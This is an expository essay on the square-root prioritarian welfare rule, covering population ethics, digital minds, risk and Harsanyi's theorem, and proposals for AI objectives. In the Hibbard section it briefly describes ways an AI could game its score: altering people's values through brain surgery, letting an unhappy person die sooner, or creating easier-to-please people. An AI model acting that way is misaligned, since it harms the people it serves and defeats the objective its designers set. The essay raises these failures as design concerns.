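Many policies affect how many people will ever live. Adler and Treich point out that the possible outcomes of a climate policy contain different numbers of people, partly because humanity might die out at different dates. They reject the usual practice of giving less weight to well-being just because it comes later, since this isn't impartial between people born at different times. The square root gives less weight to future people only if they are better off. (Hibbard's proposal for AI systems also has to deal with death and with people who don't exist yet.)

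Adding up the square roots of the benefits of everyone who exists strongly favours larger populations. One person with 100 units scores 10, while 100 people with one unit each score 100. In general, n people who share a total of B equally score √(nB), which rises with n when B is fixed. A utilitarian would be indifferent to n because the total benefit is the same. The rule favours creating more people because of the same curve that makes it favour equal shares among existing people.

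In practice, each life uses resources before it produces any well-being, which limits this effect. Suppose there are 100 units of a resource, each person needs one unit to reach a neutral life, and every further unit adds one unit of well-being. The best outcome under the rule is 50 people with a well-being of 1 each, for a total well-being of 50. One person with all the resources would have a well-being of 99.

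Views that add up well-being face a well-known problem that Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* states it as the claim that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. The square-root rule implies this too, and the second population can be much smaller than under the utilitarian sum. Suppose N people have lives at 100 and the alternative is a crowd of people at 0.01. Under the utilitarian sum, the crowd must contain more than 10,000N people to be better. Under the square-root rule, more than 100N is enough, because each person in the crowd contributes 0.1 and each happy person contributes 10. A crowd of 100N has 1% of the happy population's total well-being.

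Some utilitarians accept the Repugnant Conclusion because the crowd has more well-being in total. That defence doesn't work for the square-root rule, which can prefer the crowd even when its total well-being is far lower.

Setting zero at the worst possible life makes things much worse because, as Nebel points out, the rule would then rank enough lives barely better than the worst possible one above any number of excellent lives. If the worst life is 10,000 units below neutral, 1,005 lives that are 0.01 units better than it have a higher total score than one life 100 units above neutral. With ε above 1, every life has a negative score, and Nebel notes that the rule would then rank some number of horrible lives above a sufficiently large number of wonderful ones.

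One way to avoid this is to average the square roots instead of adding them. The person with 100 units then scores 10, while the hundred people with one unit each score 1. But averaging can rank adding one wretched life above adding many good ones. Suppose 100 people have 100 units each. Adding 100 people with excellent lives, at 81 units each, lowers the average square root from 10 to 9.5, while adding a single person at 0 lowers it only to 9.9.

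Another solution is to subtract a fixed amount for each person, so that a new life improves the total only if it is above a critical level. With a critical level of 1, each person contributes √b − 1. A life at 0.01 then counts as −0.9, and no number of such lives can outweigh a happy one. The best way to divide 100 units is to give 25 people 4 each. However, lives between 0 and 1 lower the total even though they are worth living. The Repugnant Conclusion also still follows at a higher level, because about 1,800 lives at 1.01 outweigh one at 100.

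Nebel reports that Adler now prefers a version of this in which the critical level is a neutral life and zero is somewhere below it. For example, if a neutral life is at 25, a life at 100 contributes 5 and a bad life at 1 contributes −4. This also helps with negative benefits, provided that no life is bad enough to fall below zero. But Nebel notes that once the number of people can change, the critical level makes the rule fail the test that was the original reason to choose Atkinson's family.

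A better formula is unlikely to remove all of these problems. Eckersley describes a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome implications. One is the Repugnant Conclusion, and another is that adding a few horribly tortured people is sometimes better than adding many people who are almost as happy as those already there. Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a single exact objective, and that they should be able to treat some comparisons as uncertain and, for instance, ask a human. That advice applies to the square-root rule whenever a decision affects who will exist.

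### Would the rule replace humanity?

In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a creature that gains more well-being from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. He thought this embarrassed utilitarians, who would have to sacrifice everyone to it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) argues that conscious AI systems could come close to being such creatures. Their owners could copy them quickly and run them cheaply, and they might think thousands of times faster than people do, so one could live through thousands of years of experience in a calendar year. Designers might also make them capable of more intense pleasure. The paper uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

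Frank Hong asks what should happen to humanity if such beings exist and only well-being matters. He doesn't think that only well-being matters, or that other reasons for keeping humanity are false, but he wants to give people who do a reason to keep it too. He assumes that sacrificing everyone to the monster would be wrong and looks for a formula that implies this.

Hong uses the square-root rule as his example of ordinary prioritarianism, and it fails his test. He supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times that human's well-being. If the human's well-being is b, replacing them with the ten minds changes the contribution to the total from √b to 10 × √(100b), which is 100 times as much. The rule therefore counts each replacement as an improvement, and it ranks a world of 1,000 digital minds above the world of 100 humans they replaced.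 Capping well-being at the human maximum wouldn't prevent this, because ten digital minds at the cap would still count for more than one human.

The problem comes from creating new beings as well as from their efficiency. Suppose instead that the populations are fixed, with one digital mind for each human, and each digital mind gets 1,000 times as much well-being from a unit of resources. By the division formula from earlier, humans would get about 0.1% of the resources. With 1,000 digital minds for each human, the human share would drop to about one part in a million. Humans would always get something, but whoever controlled the copying of digital minds could make their share as small as they liked.

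Hong also considers views on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. On these views, replacing a human with new beings isn't better, because it isn't better for anyone, but it isn't worse either. Anyone who holds such a view consistently has to treat any two worlds with different people as incomparable. Weaker versions, on which being better for somebody is only one consideration among several, allow replacement.

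His own remedy is to apply the concave curve to whole groups. We add up the well-being of all humans and take the square root, do the same for the digital minds, and add the two results. Suppose again that digital minds get 1,000 times as much well-being from each unit. If x is humanity's percentage of the universe's resources and y is the digital minds' percentage, we choose them to maximize

√x + √(1000y), where x + y = 100.

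Humanity gets about 0.1% and the digital minds get 99.9%. Further copying no longer reduces the human share, because the digital minds are counted together under one square root, however many there are. At this point, replacing more humans would make the world worse, as Hong wanted.

If digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient as humans, humanity would get 0.01% of the resources. Hong finds it striking that Shulman and Bostrom had suggested the same split, though they reached it differently, as an illustration of a compromise. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by giving humanity 0.01% of everything. Shulman and Bostrom think that, from an ordinary human point of view, this share could still be at least 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. The match depends on Hong's choice of 10,000 for the efficiency. With a logarithm instead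 of a square root, his formula would divide the resources about equally.

A 0.1% share of the universe's resources could be far more than humanity has ever had. But the formula sets a percentage, not a minimum amount, so humanity would still get 0.1% if the only resources were those on Earth, and hardly anyone could live on that.

Applying the root to groups also removes the priority for badly off individuals. If two people belong to the same group, the group version ranks (1, 100) above (36, 36), as the utilitarian sum does. Hong adds up well-being within groups only for simplicity, and in a draft he posted online as FSH, he says the sum within a group should probably be prioritarian as well. With square roots at both stages, humanity's share rises to about 9% when the two populations are the same size, but it again depends on the populations' relative sizes and falls to about 1% with 1,000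 digital minds per human.

Dividing people into more groups also raises the score. A single group with a total of 1,000 scores about 31.6, while two groups of 500 score about 44.7 together. Hong points out that a society could then improve the world, by this measure, by oppressing bald people slightly so that they became a separate group. To prevent this, he treats worlds that contain different groups as incomparable. This means that we have no reason to create digital minds, which he welcomes. It also means that creating a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse, which he admits is unattractive.

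This principle also threatens his main conclusion. If humanity died out, we could say either that its well-being had dropped to zero or that the world no longer contained that group. The replacement counts as worse only under the first description. Under the second, the two worlds contain different groups and can't be compared.

### Which groups, and which members?

How Hong's formula ranks worlds depends on what counts as a group. If each person is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everybody belongs to one group, it ranks worlds just as the utilitarian sum does. Hong suggests that the relevant groups are those that help to explain large differences in well-being, such as groups with a history of oppression. He doesn't offer a full theory, and he thinks we have to decide which groups matter partly by asking which distributions seem better. He compares this to David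 Lewis's account of statements about what would have happened, which relies on our judgements about those statements to decide which possible worlds are similar to ours. The comparison shows that the view can be coherent, but it doesn't give doubters a reason to think that humans should get extra weight as a group.

Shulman and Bostrom warn that special treatment for humans may resemble doctrines of racial supremacy. They propose that two minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. When a human and a digital mind have the same level of well-being, Hong's formula gives more weight to a benefit for the human than to an equal benefit for the digital mind, because the digital mind belongs to a richer group. The formula does this without assigning them different moral status. Hong accepts that a small benefit to a better-off individual can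 sometimes outweigh a large one to somebody worse off. Otherwise, he says, vast numbers of digital minds slightly below the average human level could crowd out human needs entirely.

Past well-being also counts in Hong's formula. If ancient Egyptians had a golden age, their well-being is part of the Egyptian total, so giving a chocolate bar to an Egyptian today does less good than giving it to an equally well-off non-Egyptian. Parfit objected similarly to judging populations by their average well-being, since we would then have to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to have children. Hong thinks the result is less damaging for his view, because a benefit to either person is still an improvement. He also considers it an advantage, since it could explain why a group that suffered in the past is owed reparations even after its members have caught up.

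The objection that worries him most involves a few extremely rich royals and a huge population whose lives are barely worth living. If the curve is concave enough, creating one more royal with a mediocre life would do more good than doubling the well-being of everyone in the larger population. The square root isn't concave enough for this, because doubling a group's total well-being raises its square root by 41%. When the larger population has at least as much total well-being as the royals, that increase is always more than one mediocre royal could add.

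A milder version of the problem remains. Suppose ten royals have benefits of 1,000 each and a trillion other people have 0.01 each. The group totals are 10,000 and 10 billion, so a one-unit gain to a royal counts 1,000 times as much as the same gain to one of the others. Ordinary prioritarianism would give the royal's gain almost no weight compared with the other person's.

Hong considers the philosopher Thomas Hurka's proposal to measure a large group's well-being less by its size and more by its average. This would lower the larger population's total and reduce the weight on the royals, though Hong says Hurka's view has its own problems. His other reply is to accept the result, because humans are the royals compared with insects. A rule that always favoured the masses might tell us to give everything to insects, while always favouring those with the best lives might mean giving everything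 to digital minds. Hong thinks his view is a reasonable middle ground for humanity, but poor people in a very large population would have good reason to disagree.

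## Should the square root be applied to people's prospects or to how things turn out?

Most of the comparisons so far treated outcomes as certain. When a choice involves risk, anyone using the square-root rule also has to decide whether to take the square root of people's expected benefits or of the benefits they end up with. Suppose two people can each have a benefit (a level of well-being) of 4 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. The toss gives each person an expected benefit of 5, so both will choose it if they go by their own expected benefit.

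If we take the square roots of the benefits people end up with (ex post), the toss scores √10 + √0, or about 3.16, whichever way the coin lands. The certain option scores √4 + √4 = 4, so it ranks above the toss. If we instead take the square roots of each person's expected benefit (ex ante), the toss scores √5 + √5, or about 4.47, and ranks above the certain option. The two versions rank the options differently whenever the winner's prize is between 8 and 16.

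The arguments for the rule also support different versions of it. Parfit's reason for giving priority is how badly off people are, which suggests the ex post version. Segal's argument for lotteries, which is the only argument for an ε of exactly 1/2, supports only the ex ante version, because ex post there would be no reason to hold a lottery. With claims of 30 and 15, giving the stronger claim a chance of p would score 5.48p + 3.87(1 − p) ex post, which is highest when p is 1.

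### Rejecting a gamble that everybody would take

The ex post version violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) note in *Fair Utilitarianism* that a sum of concave transforms of people's utilities can satisfy some other fairness principles, but not ex ante Pareto.

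Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, accepts the conflict and thinks the principle is wrong. In one of his cases, one of two men, Tom and Ted, is at 10 and the other is at 80, but we don't know which is which. We can raise whoever is at 10 to 20, or raise whoever is at 80 to 91. Helping the better-off man gives each of them the higher expected benefit, 50.5 instead of 50. Parfit would help the worse-off man, which also scores higher on the ex post version, 13.4 to 12.7.

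He admits that doing what is worse in expectation for everyone affected sounds absurd, but he thinks this is mainly because we confuse it with doing what is actually worse for everyone. We know that one of the two men is at 10 and that the larger benefit would do nothing for him, though we don't know which man he is.

This is a good answer when somebody is sure to lose, but it is less convincing when people's fortunes rise and fall together, as when the coin gives both people 10 or both people nothing.

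| Option | Expected benefit for each person | Ex post score | Ex ante score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 each for certain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One person gets 10, the other 0 | 5 | 3.16 | 4.47 |
| Both get 10 or both get 0 | 5 | 3.16 | 4.47 |

In the last row, nobody's interests conflict and nobody is certain to end up with nothing, but the ex post version counts just as strongly against the toss. Parfit takes the same view of such cases, because the people would get the smaller benefit if they were badly off.

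Both versions score the two tosses equally, because each adds up one number per person, which depends only on that person's own prospects. The square-root rule therefore can't reflect the views of someone who dislikes inequality, and might prefer the toss in which both people share the same luck, or of someone who fears a catastrophe, and might prefer the toss that is sure to leave somebody well off.

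In *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, Ord (2015) shows that prioritarianism sometimes favours acts that increase inequality, lower total well-being and make everyone's prospects worse. The square-root rule does this too. Suppose the toss in which both people get 10 or both get nothing is replaced by one that gives one person 8 and the other 1. (These figures are not Ord's.) The second toss always produces inequality and lowers each person's expected benefit from 5 to 4.5, yet it scores higher on the ex post version of the rule, by 3.83 to 3.16. Ord sees little to recommend such acts. The second toss does guarantee that nobody ends up with nothing, but a person would have to care about that a great deal to override what both people would choose for themselves.

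### Tossing the coin again

The ex ante version respects everyone's prospects but violates expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. In that theory, a prospect's value is the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes' values. Under its independence axiom, if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. A lottery between two equally good outcomes is therefore exactly as good as either.

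Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to applying the independence axiom to society. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, restate his example, in which a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin for it. Exactly one person gets the good either way, so by independence the two policies are equally good. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both citizens a fair chance. The ex ante version also ranks the toss higher, scoring it at 2√½, or about 1.41, and giving the good to either citizen outright at 1.

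That is attractive in Diamond's case, but less so in the opening example. There the ex ante version ranks the toss above 4 each, but ranks 4 each above either result of the toss, so anyone who follows it chooses the toss knowing they will regret the result. If they reapply the rule after the coin lands, they will want to toss again, because a new toss scores 4.47 and the result only 3.16. The same is true after every toss, so nobody ever gets the prize.

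Epstein and Segal answer that the earlier toss should still count, because once A has won fairly, A and B no longer have equal claims. Under the square-root rule, we should therefore score the whole plan from the beginning, including the chance B had. A plan to toss again if A wins would give A an expected benefit of 2.5 and B 7.5, which scores 4.32. Accepting the first result scores 4.47, so there is no reason to toss again.

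But this consistency leaves the loser worse off. In another of Epstein and Segal's examples, two people toss a coin for an indivisible unit of health worth 10 to either of them. There are also two units of money to hand out. A person gets 2 units of benefit from one unit of money and 3 from both. Epstein and Segal multiply the two people's benefits, but adding the square roots gives the same answers. Before the toss, the best plan is to give each person one unit of money, which leaves the winner with 12 and the loser with 2. After the toss, anyone who applied the rule afresh would give all the money to the loser, because the square roots would then add up to 4.89 instead of 4.88. Sticking to the plan means giving the worse-off person less weight because they once had a good chance. Someone who wanted priority for people at the bottom may find that hard to accept.

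It is also unclear how far back to start measuring people's prospects. Harsanyi asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal agree that a second lottery may do no good if nature has already held one, but they leave the starting point open. If we start before birth, when everyone arguably had the same prospects, everyone has the same expected benefit, so the square-root rule gives equal weight to everyone's small gains. The ex ante version would then rank small changes as a utilitarian does, however unequal people's lives had become.

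### Harsanyi's theorem

Each version keeps one attractive principle and breaks another. John Harsanyi, an economist, proved in 1955 that keeping both forces us to add up people's utilities with no further transform. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give these premises:

- How good prospects are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
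- How good prospects are overall also satisfies those axioms.
- Ex ante Pareto is true.

Besides independence, the axioms require that any two prospects are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. By the theorem, we can then choose a utility function for each person that represents how good that person's prospects are, so that one prospect is better overall than another exactly when its expected sum of utilities is higher. The theorem applies to a fixed population and assumes that any outcome for one person can occur with any outcome for another.

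We define a person's utility on a scale from 0, for their worst outcome, to 1, for their best. An outcome has a utility of 0.7 if it is as good for that person as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst.

The proof for two people, Ann and Bob, is short. Let V(x, y) be the overall value of an outcome in which Ann's utility is x and Bob's is y, with V(0, 0) = 0. Compare two coin tosses. One gives (x, y) on heads and (0, 0) on tails, and the other gives (x, 0) on heads and (0, y) on tails. Ann has an even chance of x or 0 in both, and Bob has an even chance of y or 0 in both, so ex ante Pareto makes the tosses equally good. Since overall value also obeys expected utility theory,

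½V(x, y) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(x, 0) + ½V(0, y), so V(x, y) = V(x, 0) + V(0, y).

When Bob's utility is 0, an outcome with utility x for Ann is as good for her as a chance x of her best outcome, so V(x, 0) = x × V(1, 0). The same goes for Bob when Ann's utility is 0. Overall value is therefore a weighted sum of the two utilities, and we can choose the units so that both weights are 1. If we also assume that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being, everyone's utility must be the same function of well-being.

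Suppose a prospect is exactly as good for a person as its expected benefit. Utility is then linear in benefit, and the utilitarian sum is the only objective left. The ex post version fails at the step about Ann alone, because 5 for certain and an even chance of 10 or nothing are equally good for her but score 2.24 and 1.58. The ex ante version fails at an earlier step, because its score for a coin toss isn't the average of its scores for heads and tails.

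One reply is to reject ex ante Pareto, as Parfit does. He compares the principle to asking what people would choose for themselves if they had an equal chance of being anybody. Both tests appeal only to self-interest, so they leave out any reason to give priority to the worse-off. He concludes that ex ante Pareto has a "built-in bias" towards utilitarianism.

Epstein and Segal reject independence for society instead. They put two principles in its place. One contradicts independence outright: when two prospects are equally good overall but some people prefer one and some the other, an even lottery between them is better than either. The other is a weaker form of independence: if two prospects are equally good, a lottery that gives them chances of 1/3 and 2/3 is as good as one with the chances swapped. With a stronger Pareto principle and continuity, these imply that social welfare is a quadratic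 function of people's utilities, meaning one built from squares and products of pairs. (Broome's pairwise rule is an example.)

The square root isn't quadratic, and it fails the principle about swapped chances. The outcomes (4, 4) and (16, 0) both score 4. A lottery with a 1/4 chance of (4, 4) and a 3/4 chance of (16, 0) gives expected benefits of 13 and 1, which score 4.61 ex ante. Swapping the chances gives expected benefits of 7 and 3, which score 4.38. Diamond's objection therefore supports taking fair chances seriously, but it doesn't support doing so by applying the square root to expected benefits.

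### What do the utilities measure?

We can also keep all three premises and the square root if we use the square root to describe how a person's utility depends on their well-being, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give as one possibility. Then a well-being of 4 for certain is as good for a person as an even chance of 16 or nothing. In the opening example, the certain option gives each person a utility of 2, and the toss gives each an expected utility of 1.58. Both people are better off refusing the toss, and the ex post version also ranks refusing higher, so there is no conflict with Pareto.

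Amartya Sen objected to Harsanyi on this basis. The theorem shows that we should add up utilities, but not that utilities measure how well off people are. Utilitarianism follows only if we also assume that one prospect is better for someone than another exactly when its expected well-being is higher, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. Broome finds this implausible at first sight, since it means that an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing all of it is as good for you as keeping what you have.

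The theorem establishes that the right degree of caution about risks to one person's well-being is also the right degree of priority for the worse-off. If it is right to be neutral about those risks, it is also right to be neutral about inequality between people. Most participants in the survey by Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues were more cautious for society than for themselves, and anyone who keeps that difference in caution on reflection would have to give up one of the theorem's premises.

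Broome and Hilary Greaves suggest another defence of Harsanyi. Perhaps there is no fact about how much better one life is than another until we decide what the quantities mean, and people's gambles are a natural way to decide. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell describe a definition of well-being that uses gambles in this way. It makes Bernoulli's hypothesis true by definition, so adding up the square roots of well-being measured that way must break one of Harsanyi's premises.

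Supporters of the square root therefore need a measure of well-being that doesn't rely on gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss several. We could ask how many people with a small benefit count as much as one person with a large one, but that already assumes that benefits add up across people. We could ask how many years in one state count as much as a year in another, but that assumes that well-being adds up over time. The most general method is to rank exchanges, for instance by asking whether moving from a neutral life to a decent one is as big an improvement as moving from a decent life to an excellent one.

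Even with such a measure, it would be a coincidence if the right attitude to risk were exactly the square root. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the premises and impartiality together imply that everyone must have the same attitude, and suggest that neutrality then stands out because it is symmetrical. This is a fairly weak argument for neutrality, but there is no comparable argument for the square root.

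### Risks to a single person

The ex post version applies priority even when only one person's well-being is at stake. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object to this in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009). In Parfit's version of their case, Tom is equally likely to turn out very badly off or very well off, and we must choose a treatment for him now. Using the earlier figures, one treatment would raise him from 10 to 20 if he is badly off, and the other would raise him from 80 to 91 if he is well off. The ex post version favours the first treatment. It would still do so if the second offered a gain of 25, even though Tom is the only person either treatment could benefit.

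Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it would be reasonable to do what is best for Tom in expectation. If he turned out badly off, we could tell him that we had taken the better bet for him. We couldn't say this if we knew Tom was badly off and helped Ted instead, because that choice never had any chance of helping Tom. They conclude that losses matter more morally when the compensating gains go to someone else. Prioritarians use the same curve in both cases, so they treat one person's possible futures as if they belonged to different people.

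The ex ante version avoids this objection because, for one person, maximizing the square root of the expected benefit also maximizes the expected benefit. But Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, doesn't recommend it. When two people face opposite risks, we know that one of them will be badly off, and he thinks we should decide as we would if we knew which one. In the opening example, that means refusing the toss.

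Parfit uses this concession against him. If Tom turns out badly off, he has the same complaint whether or not Ted faced the opposite risk, and we can give him the same reply about his expected benefit. Parfit can't see why that reply should be good enough only when Tom is alone. He adds that when we choose for an unconscious patient, it can be wrong to take a risk that the patient could reasonably have chosen to take. If the patient is awake and prefers the risk, we should respect that, because priority isn't the only thing that matters.

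*Prioritarianism: A (Pluralist) Defence* develops the last point. It accepts that one-person cases are different, but attributes the difference to autonomy. Otsuka and Voorhoeve can exclude autonomy only by assuming that we know nothing about the person's own outlook, and the article argues that this assumption commits them to controversial claims about what well-being is.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve ask us to set aside comparisons with other people, so Parfit offers a test in which inequality plays no part. In one hell, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In another, a billion people each suffer for one minute. There is slightly more suffering in the second, but he thinks the first is clearly worse, and only priority explains why. The example strongly supports priority, but it is a problem for the square root. If we extend the rule to suffering by taking minus the square root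 of each person's minutes of suffering, the fifteen people contribute about −109,000 in total and the billion contribute −1 billion. By this rule, the second hell would be more than 9,000 times worse.

The defence may also deprive prioritarians of the levelling-down objection, which they like to use against egalitarians. According to *In defense of priority and equality*, they can no longer make this objection because they can answer Otsuka and Voorhoeve only by sometimes recommending what is better for nobody. Parfit's distinction between prospects and outcomes seems to answer this, because his view never ranks one outcome above another that is better for some people and worse for none. Adler and Holtug (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, likewise define the view by how it ranks outcomes, include a Pareto principle for outcomes in the definition, and treat uncertainty as a further question. They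 also offer a person-affecting justification of priority, which appeals to how people fare and not to impersonal value. This helps against the charge that prioritarians lose sight of individuals, but Tom still gets a treatment that is worse for him in expectation.

### Should an AI's objective include a term for equality?

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, uses the theorem to argue against adding a term for equality to an AI's objective. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The post assumes that every person and the AI obey expected utility theory, that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everybody does, and that everybody shares at least one such preference. It follows that the AI maximizes a weighted sum of people's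 utilities. The post argues that equality is good only because people are risk averse, and that their utilities already reflect this. Adding a further term for equality, it argues, risks building an AI that makes "a choice that humanity unanimously disagrees with".

The argument succeeds against an AI that measures people's utilities by the gambles they would accept, takes the square root of each and maximizes the expected total. Such an AI would refuse the toss in the opening example even though both people wanted it. But the argument doesn't show that an AI should be indifferent to inequality in well-being. If people are cautious about risks to their own well-being, adding up their utilities already favours more equal distributions of it. And if people dislike inequality for its own sake, their preferences, and so their utilities, reflect that too.

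The warning about unanimity is also less serious than it sounds, because everyone disagrees with the AI only before the coin lands, when nobody knows who will lose. Afterwards, one of them is better off because the AI refused. The objection is more serious when everyone's luck is shared, since everyone would be glad of the refusal after a bad toss and regret it after a good one. One commenter says that anyone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion should say which premise they reject. Someone who agrees with Parfit can reject the post's second assumption for prospects while keeping it for outcomes.

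The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. One reply in the comments deals with utility monsters by giving them a small weight. Choosing that weight is a judgement about fairness, and a crude one, because a fixed weight stays small even if the monster is in misery.

Another comment raises Diamond's problem in a new form. One agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants 90% turned into staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. An AI that gave their utilities equal weight would be indifferent between the two results and a lottery between them, so it might make paperclips and leave the other agent with no chance. To make neither agent worse off than fighting, the AI would have to prefer a lottery to both results, which violates independence. The ex ante square-root rule prefers an even lottery, by 1.41 to 1. Other commenters suggest tossing a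 coin to decide which agent's goals to build into the AI, which would then obey expected utility theory. Both agents would get a fair chance, but only because the people building the AI had decided to toss the coin.

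## How would an AI system be given such an objective?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to make the sum of square roots the goal of a general AI system. Published proposals use the wider family of concave transforms, and some leave the exact curve open. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on existential risk, a powerful AI maximizes a social welfare function with two adjustable parameters. One sets inequality aversion, from the utilitarian sum to maximin, and the other sets how much the number of people matters. The paper warns that many people could still fare badly under an AI whose goals matched humanity's in principle.

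Before an AI can apply this formula, it needs a number for how well each person would fare under each action it might take. Hibbard proposes getting these numbers from simulated people.

### Asking simulated people to rate the future

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* divides the work between two systems. The first observes people for a set period, without acting, and learns a model of the world that includes a model of each person. The second acts, and when it considers a possible future, it lets each modelled person explore a simulation of that future and asks them to rate it from 0 to 1. Models of parents give the ratings for small children. The modelled people judge by the values they have now, not the ones they would have in that future. Otherwise the system could raise its score by changing people, for instance through brain surgery, until they liked whatever it did.

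Hibbard considers three ways to turn the ratings into a score:

| Equation in the book | Score of a possible future |
|---|---|
| 7.11 | The average rating |
| 7.14 | The lowest rating |
| 7.15 | The average of f(rating), where f is a concave transform |

He admits that there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's ratings. But a powerful system that served only one person's values would make that person a dictator, so he thinks we have to combine people's ratings somehow. He compares the common 0-to-1 scale to the principle of "one person, one vote".

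Following Rawls, Hibbard considers having the AI maximize the lowest rating, but rejects this for three reasons. The first is political. The AI would help only the least contented person, while even the most progressive societies help other people too. The second is that some people may be inconsolable. If one person rates every future at 0, the lowest rating is always 0 and the AI has no reason to prefer one future to another.

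The third reason concerns death. Suppose the least contented person is going to die whatever the AI does. If the dead score 0, the AI cannot raise the lowest rating. If the AI doesn't count the dead, it can raise the lowest rating by letting that person die sooner.

Leaving out the dead would also distort an average. Take three people with ratings of 0.81, 0.81 and 0.04, and let f be the square root. Their square roots average 0.67. If the third person died and the AI stopped counting them, the average would rise to 0.9. Hibbard therefore gives the dead a score of 0, so the death lowers the average to 0.6.

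Hibbard also uses a fixed list of people, drawn up when the system starts to act, so that the AI has no incentive to create new people who are easier to please. He doesn't think the list should stay the same forever. For example, he suggests that the people already on it could decide by consensus who else counts as human. The AI would also relearn people's values regularly, because he thinks it would be catastrophic for AI systems to run the world by values that humanity had outgrown.

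Equation 7.15 is Hibbard's compromise. The curve f has to rise and flatten smoothly across the whole scale. The square root does this except at 0, where its slope is infinite. Hibbard compares f to progressive taxes and means-tested benefits. He acknowledges that a system guided by everyone's ratings could become a tyranny of the majority, and says that how well it protects minorities depends on f.

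With the square root as f, the protection is weak. The death of someone who would have rated the future at 1 lowers the sum of square roots by 1. Raising a person from 0.9 to 0.901 adds about 0.00053, so 1,898 such gains outweigh the death. With a plain average, just over 1,000 would be enough. The death of someone who rates their life at 0.04 lowers the sum by only 0.2, which 380 such gains outweigh. The square root gives extra weight to improvements in this person's life, but their death still counts as a much smaller loss than the death of someone contented.

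Hibbard's formula applies f to the ratings of each possible future before averaging across futures, weighted by probability. This makes it an ex post rule, so an AI following it would sometimes refuse gambles that everyone would accept.

The design is also very intrusive, as Hibbard acknowledges, because the first system has to learn enough about everybody to predict their opinions. No computer could calculate the equations exactly, so a real system would have to use samples and approximations. Hibbard thinks its models could still become accurate enough, much as long-married couples learn to predict each other's tastes.

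### Counting people's options instead

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an AI that would look after people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals, whichever ones they have. They avoid asking people what they want because, they argue, people's goals change and nobody can reliably work them out from behaviour.

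To measure a person's power, the AI takes a large set of possible goals and estimates the probability that the person would achieve each one if they tried, allowing for their mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. It squares each probability and adds up the squares to get a number X. Someone who can bring about any one of k outcomes with certainty has an X of k. Squaring makes reliable options count for more. A choice between two certain outcomes gives an X of 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1.

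Each person then contributes −X^(−ξ) to the total, where ξ > 0 sets the aversion to inequality. Heitzig and Potham choose ξ = 1, so the contribution is −1/X. This corresponds to ε = 2 in Atkinson's family, compared with 1/2 for the square root. If the three outcomes at the start of this report were levels of X, the AI would narrowly prefer (36, 36) to (25, 64), while the square-root rule prefers (25, 64). The full formula for one moment is −(Σ1/X)^1.1. The exponent of 1.1 discourages the AI from giving people a lot of power at one time and little at another, without changing how it ranks distributions at a single moment.

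They chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. The table uses the two formulas to show how.

| Change in one person's options | Change in √X | Change in −1/X |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 1 | −0.41 | −0.5 |
| From 2 to 4 | +0.59 | +0.25 |
| From 2 to 100 | +8.59 | +0.49 |
| From 2 to 1,000,000 | +998.59 | +0.499999 |

Suppose two people have two options each. Under the square root, giving one person two more options makes up for leaving the other with only one. Under −1/X, even a million options wouldn't make up for it, because the first person's score can never rise by as much as the 0.5 the other loses. The square root has no upper limit, so one person's gains can outweigh any loss to another.

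But the ceiling applies to each person's gain separately, and the AI still adds the gains up. If two other people each go from two options to five, their gains total 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 that the victim loses. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the general limit. When everyone starts with two options, gains to k other people can never make up for one person losing their last choice, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, that protects the victim against only one other person. To protect someone against eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33, which is an ε of 34.

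The 2026 paper also derives the shape of the curve from a list of requirements. One is that the ranking shouldn't change if everybody's goals become harder to achieve by the same factor. Like the test about units of well-being, this leads to Atkinson's family. Another is that adding an all-powerful person to the population shouldn't change the total. The square root and every other curve with an ε of 1 or less fail this requirement, because such a person would make the total infinite.

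This requirement makes sense for a system meant mainly to prevent people from losing power. It is harder to justify for well-being, since there is no obvious reason why a wonderful life should add almost nothing to the value of an outcome. The argument therefore rules out the square root as a rule about power, but not as a rule about well-being.

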